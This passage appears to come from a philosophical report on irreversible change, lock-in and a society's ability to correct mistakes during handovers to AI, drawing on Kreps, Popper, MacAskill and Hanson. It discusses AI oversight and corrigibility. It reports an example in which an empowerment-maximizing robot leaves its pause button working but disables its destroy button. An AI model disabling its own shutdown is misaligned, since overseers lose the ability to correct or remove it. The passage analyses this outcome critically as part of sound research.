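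This dispute matters for gradual handovers to AI systems. According to *Option Value and Flexibility*, the original result of Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that today's choice doesn't directly affect how much people benefit later. But handing over more public functions this year probably does affect how much citizens benefit from every later arrangement, because staff leave and claimants adjust. Even if Narain and colleagues are right that exceptions are rare, a government that expects to learn more about AI has to check its particular case before concluding that it should hand over less today.

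### Options that later tastes might favour

People may also come to want something different. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps asked how someone unsure of their future tastes would rank menus, meaning sets of options to choose from later. A diner who prefers chicken to fish this morning may still book a restaurant that serves both, in case they change their mind by evening. Epstein describes Kreps's idea as closely related to the preferences in his own models.

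Kreps assumed that the person can rank all menus consistently, and added two conditions:

1. A menu is never worse than a smaller menu that it contains.
2. If adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings no benefit either.

He proved that anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if they had a list of possible later tastes *s* and valued a menu *A* at

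Σ maxₓ *u*(*x*, *s*)

where *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of option *x* to someone with taste *s*. For each taste, the person takes the best option on the menu, and then adds up the results. Pattanaik and Xu's third axiom required a new option to make the same difference whatever else was available, but Kreps allows a red car to add something to a train and nothing to a blue car.

Suppose a society is choosing whether to let small farms disappear permanently. With probability 0.8, people will go on preferring large estates, which they value at 10, to small farms, which they value at 4. With probability 0.2, their tastes will change, and they will value small farms at 9 and estates at 5. If both remain, the average value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9, or 9.8. If only estates remain, it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, or 9. Keeping small farms as an option is therefore worth 0.8, even though most people now prefer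 estates and will probably never choose small farms.

This method also fixes a fault in counting options, because relabelling one option as many can't inflate the loss. If someone divides the small farms into twenty variants by crop, and people with the second taste value each variant at 9, the menu is still worth 9.8, because only the best option counts for each taste. If some people may come to want vineyards in particular, the method treats that as another possible taste with its own probability. Sen's car with the defective gearbox adds nothing to the menu's value, because nobody is likely to develop a taste for it while they can have the sound one.

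But the method can miss gradual losses when people apply it one step at a time. Losing the first of the twenty variants removes no value, because nineteen equally good ones remain. The same is true of the next eighteen losses, so the whole loss of 0.8 comes when the last variant goes. A society that judged each closure separately would see no reason to object until only one variant was left, so it has to judge the series as a whole. The slow replacement of workers that Kulveit and colleagues describe might look harmless for the same reason, if each firm's decision left plenty of other firms employing people.

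### A weight for unknown value

Kreps's approach lets the value relevance filter account for options that nobody wants now. The loss of an option counts according to how likely people are to find it better than everything else still available, and how much better they would find it. The last members of the self-governing communes may have left contentedly, but if there is a reasonable chance that their grandchildren will want to live that way, the grandchildren lose something when land laws make it impossible. This reasoning does not depend on Carter's view that freedom has value apart from what people do with it.

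The filter still requires moral judgement under uncertainty, because it has to exclude some possible tastes, such as a taste for owning slaves. People also have to distinguish learning that an option is better from wanting it because somebody influenced them. Otherwise, if citizens lost the vote after AI systems had put them off politics, the filter would count little loss.

The probabilities are hard to get. Kreps's theorem doesn't supply them, because an option can have a large weight either because a person will probably want it or because they would want it very badly, and we can't tell which from their ranking of menus. A society could look for other evidence, such as how often opinion on similar questions has reversed, whether a minority already values the option, and whether current research might change people's minds. Such evidence is easy to find for a minority language. Someone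 can always imagine a reason why a broad-gauge railway might matter one day, but if that were enough, every lost option would count again, so the filter should give a loss weight only when there is some ground for thinking the option will matter.

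## Should only the loss of the ability to correct mistakes count?

Kreps's method weights a lost option by how likely people are to want it later, and people will sometimes get those probabilities wrong. A society could accept this and concentrate on being able to correct its mistakes. The correction ability filter takes this approach by ignoring the loss of ordinary options and counting only changes that damage the society's ability to notice a mistake, decide to change course and do so in time.

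Most of the changes that failed the plain test pass this one. After the Gauge Act, engineers could still report problems with the standard gauge, and Parliament could act on their reports. People who depend on electricity can still investigate the harm power stations do and close the worst of them. Handing disability claims to AI systems is less clear. It passes if officials can still find wrong decisions and employ people who could take the work back, but it fails if the last people who know how to judge a claim retire and nobody checks the decisions, even if the system works well at first.

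Under this filter, a change can also count as harmful even if it directly closes off few futures. A government that stops collecting figures on poverty can still adopt any poverty policy, but it will find it harder to tell when a policy is failing.

### Popper, Collingridge and Mill

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a political version of the idea in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted utopian engineering, in which planners rebuild a whole society to a blueprint, with piecemeal engineering, in which reformers tackle specific evils and compare the results with what they expected. If planners change everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Popper also thought that planners with a blueprint would have to ignore many complaints, including those that could show that the plan was failing.

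The size of a change is only a rough guide to whether people can correct it. A parliament can abolish elections with one short law, and citizens can also lose their influence through many small steps.

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, applied similar reasoning to machines in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He described a dilemma in which people could easily change a technology while it is new but can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He recalled that in the early days of the motor car, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem cars caused was dust from untarred roads.

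Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, because people who adopt a new technology often can't list what might go wrong, and without such a list they can't calculate quasi-option value. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to discover and do little damage in the meantime, and which people can change without great delay or expense. He also favoured keeping alternatives available and building systems that tolerate error. People can use these criteria to compare two technologies without knowing how either will fail.

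John Stuart Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery suggests why the ability to correct mistakes might deserve different treatment from other options. In *On Liberty* (1859), he held that the law should not enforce such a contract. People's choices are usually left alone out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all his later liberty in a single act. Someone who takes a bad job may also lose something for good, but can choose differently next time.

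Mill was writing about individuals who sell themselves into slavery. His argument is in one respect stronger when applied to societies, because a generation that permanently gives up self-government makes that choice for its descendants as well as for itself.

### What AI developers say

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) also proposes that AI alignment should aim at correctability instead of perfection, because any institutional arrangement for controlling AI will have flaws, as human government does.

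Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends its Claude models to have, applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. It says that humanity need not get everything right in the transition to powerful AI but does need to "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". During the current period of development, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over broader ethical principles. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct these before they spread or do damage. It adds that this doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

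The document is a statement of intent, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. It also concerns people's ability to correct AI models, which is only part of a society's ability to correct itself. A model could accept every correction from its developer even if citizens had no way to get the developer to make one.

### Noticing, deciding and acting in time

Chin and colleagues divide control into a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A society corrects mistakes in three similar steps, and it can fail at any of them. Sensing fails when information is biased, too coarse or out of date. Decision-making can fail when a choice paralyses people or they stick rigidly to an old procedure. An intervention may come at the wrong moment or in the wrong place.

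*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of how institutions can revise their decisions about AI, describes how information fails to reach the people who make decisions. Employees may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, and companies may use trade secrecy to prevent inspection. A project can then seem successful only because the people with authority never saw evidence of its failures.

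Tran uses two imaginary hospitals to separate the later steps, deciding and acting. In the first, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend an AI system, but the hospital can't act on the order because it has no safe way of working without the system. In the second, the hospital could easily switch to a different system, but it has no way of reaching that decision because nobody has a duty to consider a well-supported complaint.

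One weak step can greatly reduce the chance of correcting a mistake. If each of the three steps succeeds with probability 0.9, the chance of correcting a given mistake is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the probability of noticing the mistake falls to 0.3 and the others stay the same, the chance of correcting it falls to about 0.24. These figures are invented, and multiplying them assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. Strengthening the other two steps would help little, because a society that always decided well and acted promptly would still correct only the 30% of mistakes it noticed.

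A society may get several attempts to correct a mistake. If it could try once a year, and each attempt independently had a 24% chance of success, it would have about a 75% chance of correcting the mistake within five years. But attempts often fail for the same reason. If the company that runs an AI system also supplies the only figures on its performance, the same fault may go unreported every year.

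Correcting a mistake also means dealing with whatever others have built on it. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) discusses this problem for groups of AI agents that produce scientific claims and quickly build on one another's results. It suggests treating publication as a provisional judgement and linking each correction to the later work that relied on the contested finding. A government that found a fault in its disability claims system would similarly need to trace every claimant the fault had affected.

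These steps suggest defining an irreversible operation more narrowly, as one that permanently reduces people's ability to correct a system within an acceptable time and at an acceptable cost. Such an operation may look like a routine improvement. Suppose a ministry starts updating its claims system every week, although its auditors need three months to check a version. By the time they find a fault, the ministry has released a dozen more versions, and going back to the old one may no longer be practical. The damage would be temporary if the ministry could slow down again, but after a few years its staff and suppliers may depend on the faster pace.

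### Measuring people's power

Relative reachability measured what a robot could bring about, so it protected the robot's options. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead measures what people can bring about. Its measure is roughly the number of goals that a person can freely choose to reach, given what they know, how well they reason and how others behave. The AI system doesn't need to know which goals the person has. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives a similar measure from a list of axioms.

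In the newer version, each possible goal *g* gets a score *C*(*g*) between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

The general formula allows any exponent above 1, but the paper argues that 2 is a natural choice. Squaring the scores makes reliable control count for more than a large number of uncertain possibilities. Ignoring delay, and counting each final outcome as a separate goal, it gives these results:

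| What the person can choose | Sum of squared scores | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Either of two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 |
| Any of four certain outcomes | 4 | 2 |
| Either of two coin tosses, with four possible results between them | 1 | 0 |

The person choosing between coin tosses can influence four outcomes but has no more power than someone with no choice at all.

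To combine the power of several people, *I*₁, *I*₂ and so on, Heitzig and Potham use

−log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξ* · *I*ₕ)

where *ξ* is a positive number that determines how strongly the measure penalises inequality. With *ξ* at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 10 bits and the other has none, their combined power is about 0, even though the total number of bits is higher. With *ξ* at 3, no gain to seven other people who each start with 1 bit can make up for taking one person's last bit. A large enough gain to eight people can, however, so in a country of millions this protection would be weak unless *ξ* were much larger.

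A last formula combines power over time and across uncertain futures, penalising both periods of low power and uncertainty about what will happen. An AI system that tries to increase this quantity has a reason to be careful about irreversible acts. In one example from the paper, a person wants a robot to do one of two things but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Each step of delay reduces the person's score by 1%. The score is 0.89 if the robot obeys the first order and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time lowers the score slightly, so the robot will tend to ask once.

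In a less reassuring example, the robot has a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because losing its help for good would permanently reduce the person's power. Someone who decided that the robot was a mistake could pause it but not get rid of it. Giving people more power in this sense can therefore leave them less able to correct a particular mistake.

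The measure also doesn't fit collective decisions well. No citizen can repeal a law alone, so nearly everyone has little power over it, although together they may have a great deal. The 2026 paper mentions measuring the power of groups but doesn't develop the idea. The measure also treats all possible goals equally, so dividing one goal into twenty can change the result, as with the farming futures. Heitzig and Potham accept that the choice of goals and the level of detail could go wrong, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach. The paper's results are proofs about small invented situations, and nobody yet knows how such a system would behave among real people.

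### Present influence and permanent loss

Society could have little influence over its AI systems today and still be likely to recover it, or have a lot today and be about to lose it permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use one quantity for current influence and another for the chance of avoiding its permanent loss. *H*, for human agency, is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people will avoid permanently losing their influence, given some hazardous process such as steadily delegating more decisions to AI.

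A country under a weak military government might have a low *H* but a high *Q*, because its citizens will probably regain power when the government falls. A rich democracy whose officials are forgetting how to govern without AI systems might have a high *H* but a low *Q*. The correction ability filter is mainly about *Q*, but *H* is easier to observe. In this example, an official who used *H* alone would worry more about the first country, even though the second has the lower *Q*.

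Neither quantity can show that a permanent loss has already happened, because *H* describes one moment and *Q* is a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki also don't provide a calibrated scale for *H*, and they leave open how to count influence that some people have and others lack.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a *reversibility threshold* to mark where permanent loss begins. Beyond it, a society can't rebuild its institutions' human expertise through normal processes. His simulations put the threshold 8 to 50 years away, depending on how fast expertise erodes. These figures are best treated as illustrations, because the published equation assumes that expertise can only fall or stay level, never recover.

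Sahoo explains the threshold by arguing that an institution could in theory train new experts but would choose not to, because AI systems would do the same work more cheaply. A society beyond the threshold may therefore be able to recover its expertise but unwilling to pay for it.

### Unable and unwilling

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a similar difference in Forethought's essay on lock-in. The term "lock-in" suggests a state that a society can't leave, perhaps because nobody in it has a good way out. MacAskill points out that this misses cases in which powerful people shape a society and keep it that way indefinitely, even though they could change their minds and reform it. He regards some of these cases as central examples of lock-in.

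Whether a dictatorship passes the filter depends on who must be able to correct mistakes. If it is enough for *someone* to be able to, the dictatorship can pass, because a dictator may have excellent information, complete authority and an obedient civil service. It fails if citizens must be able to, since they can notice a mistake but their decision to change course has no effect. Requiring that citizens have this ability is more sensible, because otherwise a society could pass by giving all its power to one person.

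A public that is unwilling to reverse a decision may still be able to reverse it. Suppose a town votes every ten years on whether to reopen its railway and always decides against it. The town can still choose to reopen the railway, so it would be odd to call it locked in just because the next vote is easy to predict.

But a public can also be unwilling because someone has made it so. MacAskill suggests that future rulers might be able to design the people they govern to sincerely support the regime, and might then not need to watch or coerce them. Such people could hold free elections every year without ever noticing a mistake. They differ from the townspeople in how they would respond to good evidence that they were wrong. The town would probably vote differently if a new factory doubled the demand for trains, while the designed population would go on supporting its rulers whatever they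 did.

An official's reasons also matter. Tran treats it as a separate case when an authority knows about a problem and decides not to act, and asks whether the authority has recorded its reasons and whether others can review them. An official who keeps a flawed claims system because every alternative is worse may still be exercising the ability to correct mistakes.

### An ability that nobody uses

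*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates arrangements for governing AI by how well they allow correction. To earn its top rating, an arrangement must include an outside body with legal authority to correct, modify or halt the system, and that authority must be "demonstrably used". But Tran says that an institution can keep a credible way of correcting mistakes even if no incident has required its use. He adds that a change of course doesn't prove anyone has learned anything, since a hospital may drop an AI supplier simply because the price went up.

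Tran is right that an ability can exist without being used. A fire brigade in a town without fires can still put one out. But the stricter rating is a reasonable way to treat evidence, because people often overestimate abilities they have never tried. They can test many of these abilities without waiting for a disaster. According to Tran, a trial run of moving data to another supplier, a funded plan for keeping the service going, and experienced staff are better evidence than a list of rival suppliers or a contract that lets the hospital leave.

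Testing also helps preserve an ability that would fade without practice, as human judgement may if officials only ever approve what an AI system recommends. But frequent use of a complaints procedure doesn't prove it works. Sahoo describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution sets up a formal way to challenge its AI systems, rejects nearly every challenge, and then points to the procedure to justify handing still more decisions to those systems. It therefore matters how often well-founded complaints lead to a change.

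### Who should hold it

Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to a person or group and to a level, so one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. For example, a social media company can correct its algorithm, but its users can't. Users can choose which accounts to follow but may have no say in how the company ranks those accounts' posts.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) develops a way of training AI systems to accept changes to their goals, but warns that someone could use this openness to replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves private interests. Developers therefore have to decide who may change the goals, through which channels, and in what ways.

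Popper's view of democracy offers part of an answer for societies. He thought it was more useful to ask how to organise institutions so that bad rulers can't do too much damage than to ask who should rule. For him, a system is democratic if citizens can remove their government without bloodshed. Citizens could hardly check every disability claim, and they don't need to correct every mistake themselves. But people harmed by a mistake need a way to start an investigation, and someone the public can replace needs the authority to act on the findings.

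Spreading the ability to correct mistakes too widely can also weaken it. A public system that any citizen could halt would hardly ever run, but nobody would ever stop it if every citizen had to agree first. A society can avoid some of these problems by letting many people raise an alarm but fewer people decide whether to halt the system.

### Correction towards what?

Whether something is a mistake depends on a standard, and the filter doesn't supply one. If half the population thinks that AI systems should set interest rates and the other half thinks that this would be a disaster, they will disagree about whether ending the practice would correct a mistake. The filter therefore seems open to the same charge of circularity as value relevance.

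The best reply is that the two halves can agree to keep the ability even if they disagree about how to use it, just as people with different goals can agree that citizens should have some influence over their government. The three steps are also much easier to agree on than a list of valuable futures. People who would write different lists could all want honest statistics and governments that leave office when they lose elections.

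This reply leaves some disagreement, because people who are certain they have found the right way to live may regard the ability to abandon it as a danger. Others will have to overrule them on the grounds that anyone may be wrong. Like Kreps's method, the filter also has to separate learning from manipulation, since a company whose AI systems talked voters out of their doubts would say the voters had corrected a mistake.

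Heitzig and Potham face a similar choice between neutrality and agreement. They ask whether an AI system can be useful without any idea of people's goals, but they also suggest a middle way, in which the system gradually learns those goals and gives them more weight. If the system then changes people's goals, the measure will change too.

### Undoing good reforms

A society that can repeal bad laws can also repeal good ones. After the American Civil War, Black men in the southern states gained the vote and used it to elect hundreds of officials. Between 1890 and 1908, those states took the vote away from most Black men with new constitutions, literacy tests and poll taxes, and the people who wrote these rules believed they were correcting a mistake.

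A defender of the filter can answer that these rules did damage the ability to correct mistakes, because they stopped a large part of the population from removing governments that harmed them. Many reforms that people most want to protect, such as wider voting rights, a free press and public education, extend this ability to more people. Under the filter, repealing these reforms counts as a loss and introducing them does not.

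The answer doesn't cover reforms of other kinds. If a parliament repeals a ban on cruel farming methods, voters can still restore it. The filter can at least require that they remain able to do so, but restoring the ban won't help the animals that suffered in the meantime. A society could slow such repeals, for instance by requiring two votes a year apart, but the same rule would delay the repeal of bad laws. The case for accepting the risk that good laws will be repealed is that people who make a law permanent may be wrong about it, and nobody could then correct the mistake.

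### Rights that limit correction on purpose

Constitutions often prevent ordinary majorities from changing some rights. Germany's Basic Law goes further and forbids any amendment that would affect its principles of human dignity and democracy. Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations at all, arguing in a 1789 letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. If only damage to the ability to correct mistakes counts, Jefferson seems to be right, because entrenched rights are designed to prevent later majorities from changing what they see as mistakes.

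Mill's argument supplies a reply. He would deny a person the choice to become a slave in order to protect all that person's later choices. In the same way, a constitution that prevents a majority from abolishing elections or banning criticism takes away one power of correction to protect the rest. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the legal scholar John Hart Ely similarly argued that American judges should use their power to overturn laws mainly to keep the political process open and to protect minorities that it shuts out.

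The reply is stronger over long periods. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, point out that small risks accumulate when AI systems take many actions. If each of *N* independent actions has a probability *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The same formula applies to a parliament. If it makes 1,000 decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying its country's ability to correct mistakes, the chance that at least one will do so is 63%. If entrenched rights reduce the risk of each decision to 0.01%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. These figures are again invented, but they show why a society might accept some loss of flexibility in each decision.

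Shu and Wei want comparable limits on AI systems. They would not allow them to authorise decisions that would be very hard to reverse, to control critical resources directly, or to expand their own powers without outside approval. People would give up some speed and convenience to keep the final decision.

This defence covers only rules that protect the ability to correct mistakes, so it would not justify entrenching a tax rate or a railway gauge. It does cover the Thirteenth Amendment, since enslaved people had no part in correcting society's mistakes. But lawmakers can also entrench a wrong. The original US Constitution barred Congress from ending the import of enslaved people before 1808, and barred any amendment to that rule before then. If a protected rule is very hard but not impossible to change, later generations have some chance of correcting such errors.

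### Losses that leave the ability intact

Suppose a country has honest statistics, free elections and a capable civil service, and the last speaker of one of its languages dies before anyone records the language. The country can correct its mistakes as well as before, so the loss doesn't count under the filter. Nor would it count if the country let a species die out or flooded an ancient city to build a reservoir. People who care about these things will say that the filter excludes exactly the kind of loss that the word "irreversible" brings to mind.

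The filter has to concern a general ability to deal with mistakes, which a country can keep even if it makes some mistakes that it can never repair. Someone could reply that the country has still lost the ability to correct this particular mistake. But by that standard every irreversible mistake would pass the filter, which would then be no different from the plain irreversibility test. Even Jones would have lost the ability to correct his decision to play tennis.

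A better reply is that a society good at noticing problems and acting in time should find out that a language is dying while there are still people who can teach it. If nobody counted the speakers, or if officials ignored their appeals for schools, the loss is evidence of a weakness that will probably lead to other losses. Someone applying the filter can count that weakness and recommend repairing it.

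This still leaves out losses that a society knowingly accepts. A country might count the speakers of a dying language, debate the matter fairly and vote to spend the money on hospitals instead of saving the language. If later generations come to think this was a terrible mistake, they will still have the institutions they need to correct mistakes, but no living speakers to learn the language from. To count that loss, they would have to consider what the language was worth as well as whether the society kept its ability to correct mistakes.

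## Should only the loss of broadly endorsed futures count?

A country that fairly votes to let a language die keeps its ability to correct mistakes, so judging the loss requires a different filter. One option is the broadly endorsed states filter, which counts a change against a society only if it cuts off a future that people with differing values would accept. They don't have to think that future is the best one or accept it for the same reasons.

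To apply the filter, someone has to decide whose opinions matter, on what date, and how much agreement is enough. If *a*(*x*) is the share of the chosen people who would accept future *x* on the chosen date, the loss of *x* counts when *a*(*x*) is at least the chosen threshold *k*.

Suppose a society has three possible futures, and people can accept more than one:

- In A, most adults work three days a week, and 95% of people would accept this.
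- In B, most adults work full time, and 70% would accept it.
- In C, hardly anyone works and everybody lives on a public income, which 55% would accept.

A 60% endorsement threshold protects futures A and B, while a 90% threshold protects only A. The idea of broad endorsement gives no reason to prefer either threshold, yet a change that permanently ends full-time work counts as a loss only under the 60% threshold.

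A future can also have high national support even though most of one group rejects it. Suppose a religious minority makes up a fifth of the population, and 30% of its members accept B, compared with 80% of everyone else. The total is still 70%, but B lacks broad support across people with differing values. Requiring 60% support within each group would fix this, but a small group could then deny protection to a future that most other people want. Someone would also have to decide which groups to count.

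### Viatopia

The nearest idea in recent writing on AI is William MacAskill's "viatopia", although he doesn't propose it as a filter. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a halfway stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said "near-best" means at least 90% as good as the best future people could have. He compares viatopia to high ground that someone lost in the wilderness can climb to survey the terrain before choosing a destination.

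MacAskill contrasts this with two older approaches. Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and aim for it, but many past utopias now look dystopian, and he expects our descendants to think the same of ours. The second is Popper's piecemeal engineering, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill sees much merit in it, but thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every field) will create many huge problems at once. People will have to choose, for instance, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing down to become wiser and safer, and he doubts that a list of urgent problems can settle such choices.

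His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous. MacAskill replied that it is a framework for organising thought, but that it leads to different advice. A utopian might build an AI system to pursue a favourite moral theory, and someone solving problems one at a time might rush ahead for the medical benefits. Someone aiming for viatopia would give up some of those benefits to avoid locking in a very bad future. Wiblin objected that if AI might soon kill everyone, that is an urgent problem too. His objection has some force, because a follower of Popper can also rank problems by how bad they are.

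MacAskill bases his description of a viatopia on an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. *Societal primary goods* are things that benefit a society whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill's provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as fair deliberation and people's willingness to reflect on their values.

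These goods make the filter easier to use, because people who disagree about the final goal may still agree on an intermediate one. Wiblin compared this to a constitutional convention, and MacAskill liked the comparison. MacAskill recalled that about 40 people debated for three months over what the United States should be and agreed on a set of procedures. But his list of conditions also includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, which raises the original question of which futures to keep.

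### On track for the best, or acceptable to most?

A society can be on track for an excellent future that its members would reject. Many people in a slave-owning society would have refused the freer society that their descendants came to prefer. People can also endorse a mediocre future. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that people might engineer their own preferences, or their children's, until mediocre circumstances satisfied them completely.

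MacAskill defines viatopia by how good the future it leads to is, so recognising one requires some idea of which moral view is correct, or of what people would believe after ideal reflection. The filter depends only on what people would accept, which makes it easier to apply, but it may protect the wrong futures.

How serious this is depends on how many futures are nearly as good as the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. They say a future has half the value of the best if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

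Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, on an Earth whose environment has recovered. Most people would presumably accept it. But it might treat conscious digital beings as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, and few of its inhabitants would see anything wrong.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the danger with a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, and even a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of only about 0.48. A future that scored 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth would have a value of 0.1, although its average score across the factors would be 0.82.

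They also consider theories of value one by one. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because people could eventually affect some 20 billion galaxies. If value has an upper limit, a smaller society might come close to it. But on the theories that add up good and bad things separately, a tiny proportion of bad things can spoil the result. They find only a narrow class of theories on which mostly great futures are easy to reach, and think those theories have serious problems.

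If mostly great futures are rare, a society could keep every broadly endorsed future open and still lose most of the value it could have achieved. A test that counts only the loss of broadly endorsed futures would miss this. If mostly great futures are common, many of the broadly endorsed futures will be among them, and the test will be a reasonable guide.

However, the argument depends heavily on the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that anyone who accepts their conclusion should prefer a 60–40 gamble between the best kind of future and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit this isn't intuitively obvious. Few populations would vote for such a gamble, and someone who rejects it has a reason to doubt that the common-sense utopia loses so much.

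### Reaching a small target by agreement or trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that people are unlikely to reach a narrow target by coming to agree on it. People with different values now agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty, those who value pleasant experiences and those who value achievement will want to spend their resources differently. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles.

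Forethought argues that people may not come to want the same future, whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are such truths, they may seem so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, different people have little reason to end up with the same values, however long they think.

This suggests that broad support is most informative about the near future and about societal primary goods. If 95% of people support the three-day week today, that is weak evidence about what they would accept after a century of abundance. If people did converge on the right values, the futures they endorsed after reflection would also be the best ones, and the filter would need to protect the conditions for reflection.

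Forethought considers trade more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other reachable galaxies, leaving both with nearly everything they wanted. Neither group would choose the other's future for everyone, but both could accept the division. To detect this support, anyone applying the filter would have to ask people about whole arrangements, not just each group's ideal. They would also have to count a concentration of power that ended such bargaining as a loss, because it could cut off many acceptable arrangements at once.

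Some groups have little to offer each other. Two people who want the world to worship different gods may gain less from a bargain with each other than either would from one with an environmentalist. Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. The victim might accept the deal without endorsing it, so the filter can't count acceptance as endorsement. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his biggest worry about relying on trade.

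These arguments have made him more hopeful overall. He once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be, and now estimates it at 5% to 10%.

### Possible and probable futures

A future can remain possible but become very unlikely. Lock-in concerns likely outcomes, and so does MacAskill's definition of viatopia, which requires a society to be "on track" for a good future. A society that could physically reach a good future but almost certainly won't is not a viatopia.

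Probability seems the better standard, but it combines the chance that people try for a future with the chance that they succeed if they try. Suppose these are 50% and 80% for future B, so the chance of reaching B is their product, 40%. If employers dismantle the training that full-time jobs require, the chance of success might fall to 16%. If people lose interest in full-time work, the chance that they try might fall to 10%. In both cases, the chance of reaching B drops to 8%.

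Only the dismantled training makes B harder to reach for those who want it. People who have lost interest are more like the town that keeps voting against its railway. A filter based only on possibility would exclude both changes, and one based on overall probability would treat them as equal. It makes more sense to count a large fall in the chance of success for those who try, and to ask separately why others stopped trying.

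### Hanson on keeping values open

Before viatopia, MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what is good before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars. Its proposed length has ranged from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill now regards it as one possible form of viatopia.

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea of a long reflection in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He observes that many small choices are correlated, so within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks it would amount to world government. The pause would also change what people value, because they would grow used to a static world of discussion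 and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. With a 90% threshold, just over a tenth of the population would be enough.

Felix Stocker raised a related problem in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). To become safe enough to reflect, humanity might have to create a global government or alter human intelligence, which are among the irreversible choices it was supposed to reflect on. He also doubts that the reflection would end in agreement, because a society may not be able to combine virtues such as ancient Athens's broad participation in politics and Sparta's discipline under kings. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restricting physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress.

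MacAskill acknowledges part of the difficulty in *What We Owe the Future*, where he describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests, for example, international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a power strong enough to enforce such rules might itself fix everyone's values.

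Readers who debated Hanson's post in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defended the long reflection mostly by comparison. One said that an endless reflection would be worrying but better than AI destroying humanity, and noted that most of human history was static by modern standards. Another thought advanced AI would probably arrive long before a reflection lasting several centuries had reached any conclusions. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry is more moderate, suggesting that it may make little sense to separate reducing the risk of catastrophe and keeping moral options open into two stages, because these goals constantly conflict.

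Hanson's criticism is strongest against an attempt to stop all irreversible change, which the filter doesn't require. A society can accept the loss of the broad-gauge railway and protect only a few futures. But it still needs someone to protect them, and MacAskill wants viatopian structures to be stable enough that people can't easily overturn them. The more futures a society protects, the more enforcement it needs and the closer it comes to what Hanson fears.

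### Whose opinion, and when?

Hanson's point that a pause would change people's values applies to other large changes too. So it matters whether the filter uses people's current opinions, the opinions they would have after reflection, or the opinions of those who will live with the result.

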